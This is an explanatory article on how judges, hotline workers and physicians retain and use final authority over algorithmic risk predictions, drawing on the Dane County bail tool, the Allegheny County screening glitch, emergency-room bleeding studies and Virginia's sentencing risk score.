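# Human Final Authority over Algorithmic Predictions in High-Stakes Decisions

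## How a person and a prediction share one decision

In many high-stakes decisions, an algorithm estimates how likely a bad outcome is, and a person decides what to do about it. Courts work this way when they set bail, as do some child protection agencies, hospitals and insurers. The algorithm is a decision aid, which means it informs the decision but does not carry it out. Its output may be a risk score, which is a number expressing the predicted chance of the bad outcome (usually if nobody intervenes), or a recommendation, which is a proposed action. The person has the final say if they can accept, change or reject that output before it takes effect. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) observe that people keep this authority even where research has warned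 of their weaknesses. They give human agency and accountability as two of the reasons, which leave open whether the authority also leads to better decisions.

### One bail hearing

WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) describes a case that shows the parts of a decision shared by a person and a prediction. In May 2018, Eddie Armstrong, 27, was in the Dane County Jail in Madison, Wisconsin, with three misdemeanor cases pending. One arose from a fight on May 15 in which, according to the criminal complaint, he threw his fiancée to the floor, punched her and took her phone when she called 911. He had also missed a court date. After 11 days in jail, he got a bail hearing. The likely results were a signature bond, which would let him go home on a signed promise to return, or a cash bond, which would keep him in jail unless he could deposit the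 money. His lawyer thought it unlikely that he could.

Dane County was then trying out the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed. R Street Institute (2023) lists its nine inputs: age at arrest, whether the current offense is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier incarceration sentence. Staff look these up in databases, and each factor carries points. The point system is fixed and public, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. The points become two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for elevated risk of a new violent arrest. Armstrong scored 4 for failing to appear and 3 for a new arrest, with no flag.

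The proposed action comes from a second step, which Dane County called the Decision Making Framework. This step combines those scores with local policy, law and resources. For Armstrong, the proposed action was a signature bond with no conditions.

The commissioner, the judicial officer who runs these first hearings, has other information besides the prediction. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe several sessions they sat in on. The commissioner rereads the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The prosecutor talks about the charges and the criminal history. The public defender uses a one-page interview from the jail to talk about the arrestee's home, family and job. Each hearing typically takes three to seven minutes, and a session covers 20 to 40 people.

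At Armstrong's hearing, the prosecution asked for $300 in cash, and the defense asked for a second chance. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call," said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment," and ordered the signature bond. Two months later, Armstrong came to court with no new crimes on his record. In October, he missed a 10 a.m. sentencing hearing because he thought it was in the afternoon, but he came later that day.

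Cornell Watson appeared in the same building on the same day, facing six felony charges that included bail jumping. The tool recommended a signature bond for him too. The prosecutor wanted $3,000 in cash, and the commissioner overrode the tool's recommendation and set $1,000, according to *Can Data-Driven Pretrial Decisions Fight Bias?* from the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism.

### Notation, and the threshold

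*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) offers a notation that fits both cases. The recorded facts are X, here the nine inputs, and the algorithm's prediction is f(X). The person may also have private information, U, which consists of facts about the case that the algorithm lacks, such as a job that starts on Monday. The person also picks up irrelevant cues, or noise, ε, such as the arrestee's bearing or the commissioner's fatigue late in the session. The person's prediction is therefore a different function, g(X, U, ε). The decision is D and the outcome is Y, for instance whether the arrestee misses court.

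U and ε are harder to tell apart than the notation implies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count an expression of remorse as U and demeanor as noise (ε), but a judge observes both in the same person within the same few minutes. Determining whether either one predicts anything requires data that judges rarely get.

A prediction does not settle a decision until somebody fixes a threshold, the predicted risk above which intervening is better than not intervening. The idea entered medicine through Pauker and Kassirer, whose model, as *The threshold model revisited* sets it out, looks for the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. The derivation is short. Let c be the cost of intervening on someone who did not need it, and b the benefit of intervening on someone who did. If the risk is p, intervening brings an expected gain of p × b and an expected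 loss of (1 − p) × c. The two are equal when

p = c / (c + b),

and that value is the threshold, t.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a cancer example in which an unneeded intervention does 5 units of harm, a missed cancer 95, and a cancer that doctors find and treat 15. The benefit b of treating a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the risk threshold t is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6 percent. Intervening is right at that level of risk even though about 94 in 100 patients do not have cancer, because a needless intervention does much less harm than a missed cancer.

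The formula can also be used in reverse to find the trade-off a threshold implies. Anyone who intervenes at a threshold t is treating one missed case as equal to (1 − t) / t needless interventions. A commissioner who demands cash at a 20 percent risk of a missed hearing is in effect accepting four needless demands to prevent one absence. Data cannot show whether that ratio is right, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative. The formula also requires calibrated predictions, meaning that about 10 percent of people with a predicted risk of 10 percent go on to have the outcome. A PSA score of 4 out of 6 is a rank, not a probability, so in Dane County the cutoff is part of the framework that converts scores to recommendations.

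A person can therefore override a prediction for two different reasons, and either could have led to the $1,000 in Watson's case. The commissioner may have thought the risk was higher than the tool's scores implied, because of something in U (or in ε). Or he may have accepted the scores but had a lower threshold than the county's.

### Forms of final say

Asmus had to pick a bond himself, and the recommendation was advice, one of several things in front of him. Dane County likewise tells the public that the tool does not replace the discretion of the commissioner or judge. But a person with the final say can have a much smaller role than this, and a good test is to ask what happens if they do nothing.

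When a person must approve a proposed action, nothing happens until they sign. Dane County's commissioners were close to this position whenever the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, since they ordinarily then ordered one, although that proposal came from a lawyer, not an algorithm. With a veto, the action goes ahead unless the person stops it. The county handled supervision after release roughly this way. When a commissioner referred an arrestee to the pretrial office and the case had a PSA printout, staff applied the printout's recommended level of supervision unless the commissioner had specified another. Greiner and colleagues found that commissioners rarely if ever did, so the printout, which was only advice on bail, almost always determined the level of supervision in these cases.

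A human decision-maker has the smallest role when hearing an appeal. By then the decision has taken effect, and the person it affects has to ask for a review. Wisconsin law let arrestees request one from a circuit judge as often as every 72 hours, but in practice a case had one review, or two or three at most. Few of the judges chose to look at the printout. One who did, Nicholas McNamara, studied the two risk scores and the records they were based on, and paid little attention to the recommendation.

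### Where the question arises

Many of these decisions are both safety-sensitive and equity-sensitive. A decision is safety-sensitive if a mistake can injure or kill someone. It is equity-sensitive if it distributes liberty, money or work, and mistakes may harm some groups more than others.

- In bail and sentencing, a judge weighs a defendant's liberty against the safety of other people, using criminal records that partly reflect where police make arrests.
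- In child protection, a worker decides whether to investigate a family. A missed case can cost a child's life, and a needless one brings the state into a home, often a poor one.
- In diagnosis, a doctor decides whether to test or treat, and an error in either direction can harm the patient.
- In insurance, a reviewer decides whether to refuse payment for care, which can leave a sick person untreated and weighs most on those who cannot pay themselves.
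- In hiring, a manager decides whom to interview or employ, and a small bias repeated over thousands of applicants can shut a group out.
- With weapons, an operator decides whether to fire on a target that software has picked out, and nobody can reverse the result.

The equity of a decision depends on both the score and how the person responds to it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read vignettes about defendants, some with a risk estimate and some without. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5 to 44.4 percent for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8 to 61.2 percent for relatively poor defendants.

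### Meehl and the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl put the underlying question in its modern form in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a prediction "clinical" if a person combines the facts of a case in their head, and "statistical" if a fixed rule combines them. He found only about 20 studies that compared the two, and they favored the rule. Many more studies followed, and Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface from 1996 in which Meehl wrote that no more than 5 percent of 136 studies favored the clinician. According to the retrospective *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), his early conclusion has stood up extremely well.

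A commissioner with 30 cases in an afternoon has to rank them somehow, and the record of similar people is a better basis than most. Meehl's opponents held that nothing about one person can be inferred from a group's rate. Gordon Allport, another psychologist, argued that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so. This is a weak objection to using statistics at all, but Allport was right that a person can differ from the group in ways that matter. Meehl gave an example himself, in which a formula gives a professor a high chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the formula's prediction. The formula could not have included the broken leg, because such facts are too rare and too varied for past data to supply a weight.

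In the notation, the broken leg is an item of U so informative that it outweighs f(X). It is the best argument for letting a person override, provided the person can tell a broken leg from a weak cue. Someone free to override for the first is also free to override for the second, and every override on a weak cue gives up some of the formula's accuracy. The case for overrides therefore depends heavily on how often broken legs occur in practice. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, model one extreme, in which the person has no private information. The ideal decision then depends only on facts the algorithm already has, so a person who departs from it is wrong, and the problem becomes how to steer them back. Xu and Dean concede that some readers will find the assumption unpalatable.

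### What a fair comparison needs

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) distinguish three arrangements to compare: a human alone, an algorithm alone, and a human with an algorithm. If the third does better than both of the others, the result is called complementarity, which is what most people hope for when they give an expert a decision aid.

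Agreement between a person and an algorithm is poor evidence that the algorithm influenced the decision. In the Dane County trial, the commissioner's decisions matched the tool's recommendation about 70 percent of the time in cases where he had not seen it. Measuring the effect of the tool's printout requires showing it in some cases and withholding it in others at random, as that trial did. This compares a human alone with a human using the algorithm. Evaluating the algorithm alone is harder because no court there let the tool decide, and two obstacles make it hard to estimate what would have happened if one had.

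The first problem is selective labels, meaning that outcomes are visible only for some decisions. Armstrong went home, so his later conduct is on record, but nobody can know what Watson would have done on a signature bond. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes this to the data coming from the same decision system one hopes to improve.

Assuming that people who stayed in jail would have behaved like released people with the same scores can bias a comparison between a judge and an algorithm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 arrestees have the same score and a judge releases 60 of them, of whom 12 (20 percent) miss court. If the other 40 would have missed court at the same rate, an algorithm that released all 100 would lead to 20 absences. That estimate is about right if the judge was reacting to noise. But if the judge held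 the 40 because of real signs that they would flee, and half of them would have done so, releasing everyone would lead to 32 absences. The recorded data are the same in both cases, so assuming equal rates rules out in advance the judge's skill at spotting risks that the score misses, which the comparison is supposed to measure.

The second obstacle is that decisions have aims that the outcome data do not record. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. A sentencing judge may care about retribution and deterrence, in which case a long sentence for a low-risk offender is not evidence that the judge misjudged the risk. Even for bail, Wisconsin law lists the gravity of the offense as a factor to consider and allows conditions that protect witnesses from intimidation. If these decisions are scored only on missed hearings and new arrests, those made for other reasons look like errors.

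The recorded outcomes can also be odd. Greiner and colleagues count a failure to appear only when the absence led to a bench warrant. The court canceled the warrant it had planned for Armstrong in October, so his missed hearing probably doesn't count.

### Two ways to misuse a prediction

Automation bias is following an algorithm despite available evidence that it is wrong. The bias checklist gives an example from pathology, where doctors used a model to help distinguish types of liver cancer. Their accuracy rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong, although they had the tissue to examine in both cases. McNamara, the Dane County judge, complained about this sort of trust, saying that some people treat a risk assessment "like a Magic 8 Ball that works."

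Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when it is known to be more accurate. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* notes that much research has focused on people's failure to move far enough toward algorithmic advice. But in that study's forecasting task, where people and the model performed about equally well, overconfidence in the algorithm could also do harm.

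Labeling an override as aversion, or compliance as automation bias, requires knowing whether the person or the prediction was more likely to be right. WisContext quotes a Milwaukee County commissioner who released a woman despite a missed hearing and said he would be less sympathetic next time, "regardless of what the tool says." He may only have a lower threshold for repeat absences, even though the remark sounds like aversion. Since the PSA counts missed hearings, her next score could well have been higher anyway.

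## What the person knows that the algorithm does not

Most private facts are less decisive than a broken leg, and the person has to judge whether they are strong enough to change a decision.

### Where private information comes from

A physician can ask a patient about facts that are missing from an algorithm's data, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. Emergency departments use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score to judge how dangerous a patient's gastrointestinal bleeding is. Its nine inputs include pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin, but not blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) adds that the patient's health record may not mention them either, for instance if the patient has rarely seen a doctor.

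Other facts, such as Meehl's broken leg, are too recent for the algorithm to have. *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) gives the example of an emergency dispatcher who knows from experience how flash floods affect traffic. During a storm, the dispatcher may expect delays on all the shortest routes before anyone has reported where the flooding is.

A person can also learn from how someone speaks and behaves. A child abuse hotline worker hears the caller's tone and any background sounds, and *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) lists both among the things that the hotline's data omit. These cues are also the hardest to distinguish from the noise (ε) described in the last section, because a frightened caller and an irritable one can sound alike.

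Sometimes the algorithm's data are wrong, and the person can see the correct facts. Sometimes the case is unlike those in the training data. When Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for its child welfare hotline, the tool at first could not score a report if the database held nothing about the children, as is usual for newborns. A worker may have no special skill with such families either, but can ask the caller questions.

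### When a new fact justifies an override

Suppose a hotline worker's decision aid gives a family a calibrated risk of 0.30, and the agency's threshold for investigating is 0.40. The worker then learns something that is not in the data. The simplest way to tell whether it should change the decision is to use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The family's odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43, and the odds at the threshold are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. To bring the family to the threshold, the new fact must therefore multiply the odds by at least 0.67 / 0.43, or about 1.56.

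A fact's likelihood ratio is the number by which it multiplies the odds. Among families with the same recorded facts, it is how many times more common the fact is in those who go on to have the bad outcome than in those who do not. In an invented example, 1,000 such families have a score of 0.30, so 300 will have the bad outcome and 700 will not. Suppose callers report that a violent former partner has just moved back in for 30 percent of the 300 and 10 percent of the 700. The likelihood ratio is 3. Callers have reported this for 90 families who will have the bad outcome and 70 who will not, so the risk for these families is 90 / 160, or 0.56. That is well above the threshold, so the override is justified.

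Now suppose the caller sounds agitated for 36 percent of the 300 and 30 percent of the 700. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the risk becomes 108 / 318, or 0.34. The agitation is evidence in favor of investigating, but it does not justify an override.

The further the score is from the threshold, the stronger a fact must be to change the decision. At a score of 0.38, a likelihood ratio of 1.09 is enough. At 0.05, the ratio must be nearly 13, which is close to the strength of evidence in the broken-leg example.

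People often overrate weak facts, and doing so can erase the gain from acting on a strong one. A threshold of 0.40 fits an agency that counts a needed investigation as a gain of 3 units and a needless one as a loss of 2. A worker who overrides only for the returning partner gains 90 × 3 − 70 × 2 = 130 units. If the worker also overrides whenever the caller sounds agitated, and the two facts occur independently in both groups of families, the worker investigates about 425 families, of whom 166 will have the bad outcome and 259 will not. The worker then loses 20 units (166 × 3 − 259 × 2), and would do better never to override, despite having excellent private information about 160 families.

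The other standard mistake is to count a fact again when the score already reflects it. Suppose the file contains two earlier reports about the family, and such a history is three times as common among families with the bad outcome as among families without it. If the algorithm has already used those reports properly, the history adds no information among families with the same recorded facts, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the risk is still 0.30. A worker who multiplies the odds by 3 anyway gets 0.56, the same result as if the violent partner had moved back in.

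Most real facts partly overlap with the score, which makes this mistake hard to avoid. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls it correlation neglect, meaning that people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information when both draw on shared evidence. In the paper's model, the effect of giving someone a prediction is the value of what it adds to their knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. If the penalty is larger, an informative prediction makes decisions worse. This can't happen to someone who combines evidence correctly, because at worst they could ignore the prediction.

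*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. Giving them contextual information that the AI lacked improved their performance, but giving them the AI's predictions did not improve it on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

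### The Allegheny County glitch

The best-known field evidence that workers can catch an algorithm's errors arose by accident in Allegheny County. In August 2016, the county's hotline workers began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of neglect or maltreatment to investigate, or "screen in." For each child in a report, the tool estimates the chance of another report and the chance that the child will be placed outside the home. It converts these to scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest. In the period studied, a placement score of 18 or more also triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which a worker could override only with a supervisor's approval.

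The county later discovered that some inputs had been wrong. Live database queries were returning zeros for counts and yes-or-no indicators that should have been positive, so a parent's past contact with the child welfare system could vanish from the calculation. A smaller source of error was changes over time in people's roles in a case, such as who was the alleged perpetrator. The workers did not know about the problem, which lasted until February 2019, according to Cheng and Chouldechova. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the score that workers saw with the score that the same model gave once it had the right inputs. Below, "correct score" means the second of these, although it may still misjudge the family.

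The errors were frequent and mostly small. A longer paper with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, gives counts for 10,946 reports up to December 2017 on which workers had some discretion. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of them, too high in 24 percent and right in 22 percent. Near the cutoff for the mandatory flag, even a small error could change whether a report was flagged. Of the 2,849 reports that should have carried the flag, 1,958 did not, while only 41 reports carried it by mistake.

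Workers used the tool but did not simply follow the displayed score. They screened in 71 percent of reports whose correct score called for a flag, up from 58 percent before the tool arrived. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the rest. After an investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families in that range whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Workers treated reports that should have carried a flag about the same whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

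Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They screened in 66 percent of reports that displayed a mandatory flag, and 57 percent of those that displayed one by mistake. There were few mistaken flags, so the 9-point difference is weak evidence of skill. Fogliato and colleagues read the later outcomes of the mistakenly flagged cases as a hint of automation bias. Cheng and Chouldechova found the same imbalance in data from December 2016 to July 2018. Among similar reports with the same displayed score, workers were 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a family whose score was too low, but under 4 points less likely to screen in one whose score was too high. Workers may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about making a needless visit, or scores that were too high may have been harder to spot.

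Workers could catch the errors because they had the call itself and the county's database, which recorded the missing history correctly. They also entered the information on a report before the tool gave them a score, and a call took 25 to 35 minutes from start to finish, far longer than a bail hearing in Dane County. The tool displayed no input values, so nobody could see the false zeros directly. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that displaying them might have exposed the glitch or persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the database.

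Access to the records looks like a better explanation for the workers' success than the other possibility the researchers raised, that many had learned the job before the tool existed. In later evidence, when a report had no mandatory flag and its score was too low, experienced workers, workers hired after the tool arrived and temporary staff all raised their screening rates by 14 or 15 points, which suggests that earlier experience was not the main reason.

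This makes the glitch a slightly awkward example of private information. A worker who noticed a history that the tool had lost was restoring X, not adding U, because a tool with working queries would have had that history too. The finding supports keeping a person in the process as protection against broken software, but it is much weaker evidence that people improve on software that works.

The study is also retrospective and covers only one agency. Nobody assigned the errors at random, and neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the glitch afterward. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the facts of a case, so families with wrong scores differed from the others in ways that workers could have noticed without suspecting the score. False zeros can affect only families with something on record, whose files would worry a worker anyway. The evidence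 shows that workers did not follow the score blindly, but we cannot infer from it how often they would catch a different kind of error. The outcome data are also incomplete because social workers could open cases only for families that the hotline had screened in, which is another instance of the selective labels problem.

Fogliato and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the tool alone had selected reports for investigation, taking those with the highest displayed scores at the same overall rate as the workers. It would have selected 66 percent of reports involving Black children and 51 percent of the others, while the workers selected 62 and 53 percent. The workers' gap was narrower, but the tool was malfunctioning at the time.

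### Testing for knowledge outside the data

Meehl found that experts rarely predict more accurately than algorithms. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that this goes against the intuition that meeting someone gives an expert valuable information. Alur and colleagues show that an expert can have such information and still be less accurate than an algorithm. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity X, an unrecorded quantity U and some noise. The algorithm uses X precisely. The expert sees both X and U but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and is a little erratic. The algorithm can be far more accurate, yet the expert's prediction contains information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

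Their test therefore checks instead whether the expert's decision still helps to predict the outcome once X is known. A physician might admit one of two patients with identical recorded facts and send the other home. If the physician had nothing else to go on, the choice was arbitrary, and swapping the two decisions should be as likely to improve the results as to worsen them. The test pairs up many such patients, swaps the decisions within each pair at random, counts the errors, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the real decisions produce fewer errors than nearly all of the shuffled versions, the physicians must have been using information outside X.

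Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018, using the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score as X. A decision to admit counted as right if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. A decision to discharge counted as wrong if the patient died or had to be readmitted in that time. Physicians admitted 86 percent of patients, although only about 42 percent of all patients needed it, and their decisions were right 55 percent of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score of 2 or more was right 60 percent of the time. Under that rule, 98 percent of the patients who needed admission were admitted, compared with 99 percent under the physicians' decisions.

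Although the score looks at least as good as the physicians by that comparison, the physicians knew something that the nine inputs did not contain. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two patients' decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed one in only 2. Chance alone would produce a result that lopsided less than once in a thousand tries. In the other 956 pairs the swap made no difference, usually because a physician who admits nearly everyone had admitted both patients. The test is therefore good at detecting whether physicians have private information, but not at measuring how much they have.

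The analysis also pools all the physicians, so it cannot separate skilled ones from unskilled ones, a difference that matters a great deal among bail judges. It assumes that the decision does not itself change the outcome. That is a strong assumption in a hospital, although here a separate specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed a procedure.

Identical patients soon run out as the number of inputs grows. Even with nine, most patients were almost unique. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, deal with this by grouping patients who "look the same" to a whole class of algorithms. Formally, a set of patients S qualifies if, for every algorithm f in the class,

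|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. Within such a group, in other words, no algorithm in the class has predictions that vary much in step with the outcome. With a class of simple decision trees, the bleeding patients fell into seven groups, and the physicians' decisions still tracked the outcomes inside them.

An expert who passes this version of the test may know extra facts or may just have a better rule for using the recorded ones. Extra facts are the only explanation if the class of rules is broad enough to include any rule a person could work out, as *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) points out, but the class of simple decision trees is far too narrow for that.

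In the same work, adding the physicians' decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 on 724 new patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians did know things the algorithm did not, but this knowledge added little accuracy across all patients, so the practical question is in which cases it matters.

### When models read the notes

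All of these results depend on what X contains. If a nurse writes in the chart that a patient takes a blood thinner, a physician who reads the chart has information that the nine inputs leave out, but so does a language model given the chart. Much of what older studies count as private information is private only because nobody had put it in a table.

Language models that can read free text also weaken Meehl's argument about rare facts. Such a model can infer from general knowledge, without past data on broken legs, that someone who broke a leg this morning is unlikely to go to the cinema. It could still misjudge how much a less dramatic fact should change the risk estimate, as people do.

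The notes may even contain information that the person has missed. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a way to train language models to find decision-relevant information in free text that the available judgments do not yet reflect, so that the models can explain it to the person deciding. This partly reverses the human advantage, since the person had the same text and did not use it.

Models can read scans, but the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment benefited from contextual information that the AI did not have. Some of that information could go into a model along with the image, but someone has to supply the rest first. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that radiologists spend most of their time on work other than diagnosis, such as talking to patients and other clinicians.

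Recording those conversations would turn a caller's tone or a patient's remark into data, but it would not capture a fact that comes out only if someone thinks to ask. A model that conducts the interview could ask too, although people may be less frank when they know a machine is recording them. Some knowledge is also hard to write down. Sturt notes that expert beliefs are often a "vibe" rather than a number, and that they may be wrong. A shop manager may favor certain stock because they know the local customers well, or merely because they have an aim other than revenue.

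Making a model more capable therefore does not give it more information. Amin and colleagues treat a person and an AI as drawing on a common pool of sources, and measure their overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. If the AI's sources stay fixed, this share stays roughly constant as the AI improves. For example, better software that reads the same hotline database still has no access to the call itself. Even so, in their model the AI alone eventually does best if people do not get better at using it. The person still has private information, but the errors from counting shared information twice come to outweigh what it adds.

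Richer inputs may also make people and models err on the same cases. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that combining human and model predictions can guarantee an improvement when their errors are negatively correlated, meaning that one tends to be too high where the other is too low. A physician and a model that rely on the same misleading note would probably err in the same direction, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

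Richer inputs make it harder to measure how far the human advantage has already shrunk. The exchange test needs patients with nearly identical records, and no two charts full of free text are alike. Alur and colleagues mention the alternative of training one model on the recorded facts and another on those facts plus the expert's decision, then comparing how well they predict new cases. A hospital that adds notes and scans to its model would have to repeat that comparison, because a result for nine inputs does not carry over to the expanded set.

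## Aims that a risk score leaves out

A person may have good reason to override an algorithm even without knowing anything beyond its data. A risk score predicts one outcome, such as a new arrest, while the person who decides is responsible for several. A sentencing judge has to consider what punishment an offender deserves, whether there are grounds for mercy, what a prison bed costs, and whether similar offenders get similar sentences. The judge also has to consider whether intervening would do any good, which most risk scores do not address.

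### Level of risk and benefit of acting

Because a risk score usually assumes that nobody intervenes, it provides no information about how the same person would respond to an intervention, as Imai, Shin and colleagues point out in *Triage Score* (2026). They propose a triage score, which takes into account the outcome under each available decision. In the simplest bail case, a judge either releases a defendant on a promise to return or demands cash, and the outcome is whether the defendant has a new arrest. A defendant who pays the cash goes home too, and one who cannot pay may get out later, so a new arrest is possible either way. There are then four groups of defendants:

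- Safe defendants would have no new arrest under either decision.
- Preventable defendants would have a new arrest only if the judge released them without bail.
- Backlash defendants would have a new arrest only if the judge demanded cash, for instance because a spell in jail cost them a job.
- "Hopeless" defendants, as the paper calls them, would have a new arrest either way.

Cash bail reduces crime only in the preventable group. A perfect risk score would identify everyone in the preventable and hopeless groups, since they would all be arrested again if released, but it could not distinguish between the two groups.

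Two defendants, A and B, might each have a 30 percent risk of a new arrest if released. Cash bail would cut A's risk to 5 percent but leave B's at 30. A rule based on the risk score has to treat them alike.

Now suppose that a new arrest costs 1 unit and that cash bail costs 0.10, counting both the defendant's loss and the jail's expenses. Releasing either defendant has an expected cost of 0.30. Demanding cash costs 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 for A and 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 for B, so the judge should demand it from A and release B. In general, intervening is worthwhile when

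p₀ − p₁ > c,

where p₀ is the risk without the intervention, p₁ is the risk with it, and c is the cost of intervening as a share of the cost of the bad outcome. The threshold formula in the first section used p₀ alone because it assumed that everyone who needed the intervention would get the same benefit from it.

Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, because the judge makes only one of the two decisions. Even the two risks together do not determine the sizes of the groups. A hundred defendants like B could be 30 hopeless and 70 safe, in which case bail changes nothing. They could also be 30 preventable, 30 backlash and 40 safe, in which case bail prevents 30 arrests and causes 30 others. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring additive values, which means that the value placed on what happened cannot depend on what would have happened under the other decision.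 The two risks are then enough to choose the better decision, but the framework cannot attach an extra penalty to only the arrests that bail caused.

A judge may accept that a 30 percent risk score is accurate and still be right to release the defendant. But the effect of bail on one person is harder to judge than their risk, and the judge never sees what would have happened under the other decision. An override based on the expected effect of bail can be as mistaken as one based on a weak cue.

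### Youth and desert in Virginia

Some aims are unrelated to what an intervention would achieve. The best evidence on how such aims affect the use of a risk score comes from Virginia, which abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state also set out to divert 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and chose a risk score to select them.

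The tool went statewide in July 2002. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. It ranked them by the likelihood of a new felony conviction within three years of their return to the community. If the score was low enough, a box on the cover sheet read "Recommended for Alternative Punishment." The alternative could be probation, another sentence without custody or, for people facing prison, a shorter term in jail. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

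Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only 9. Young people do reoffend more often, but courts have long given them lighter sentences because they are less mature and so less to blame. Stevenson and Slobogin examine this conflict in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*. It is especially awkward under Norval Morris's "limiting retributivism", the theory that most uses of risk scores in sentencing adopt, according to *Assessing Risk*. Under this theory, the punishment an offender deserves sets an upper limit, and risk can affect the sentence only below that limit. Youth therefore lowers the maximum sentence while raising the risk used to choose a sentence below it.

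In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how judges used the tool. A recommendation for diversion made offenders who scored just low enough to get it 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, but judges followed the recommendation in only 44 percent of cases. Offenders under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get a diversion than older offenders with the same score and guidelines sentence, whether or not the tool recommended one. The *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that young offenders' sentences were about 23 percent shorter after adjusting for the score, the guidelines, the judge and other personal characteristics.

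The tool did not achieve what the state wanted. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, so the overall incarceration rate for eligible offenders stayed the same. New felony convictions did not fall, even though shifting prison time toward riskier people should have reduced crime. The main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point. Judges also came to use the tool less, diverting 45 to 50 percent of the people it rated low-risk in the early years and 35 to 40 percent later.

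Stevenson and Doleac then simulated full compliance, in which everyone with a low score got a sentence without custody and everyone else got the sentence that a model predicted from the score and the guidelines alone. The table compares the simulation with what happened after the tool was introduced.

| Change in the gap between groups | Judges free to override | Full compliance (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
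| Chance of incarceration, under 23 compared with older | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length, under 23 compared with older | +12% | +45% or +53% (the paper gives both) |
| Chance of incarceration, Black compared with white | no clear change | +3.7 points |
| Sentence length, Black compared with white | no clear change | +8%, not statistically significant |

The result for age held under every definition of compliance that the researchers tried, but the result for race shrank and lost statistical significance when compliance meant giving low-risk people facing prison a short jail term instead of no custody. The 2024 version of the article also finds that compliance would have meant less incarceration overall. By using their discretion, judges protected young offenders from much longer sentences but gave up part of the reduction in incarceration that the legislature had asked for.

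Leniency toward the young only partly explains why crime did not fall. The tool was also a weak predictor. In a randomly chosen pair of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the person who reoffended had the higher score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A more complex model that the researchers built reached only 59 percent. They also checked whether incarceration made people more likely to offend later, which could have canceled out the gains, and found no sign that it did.

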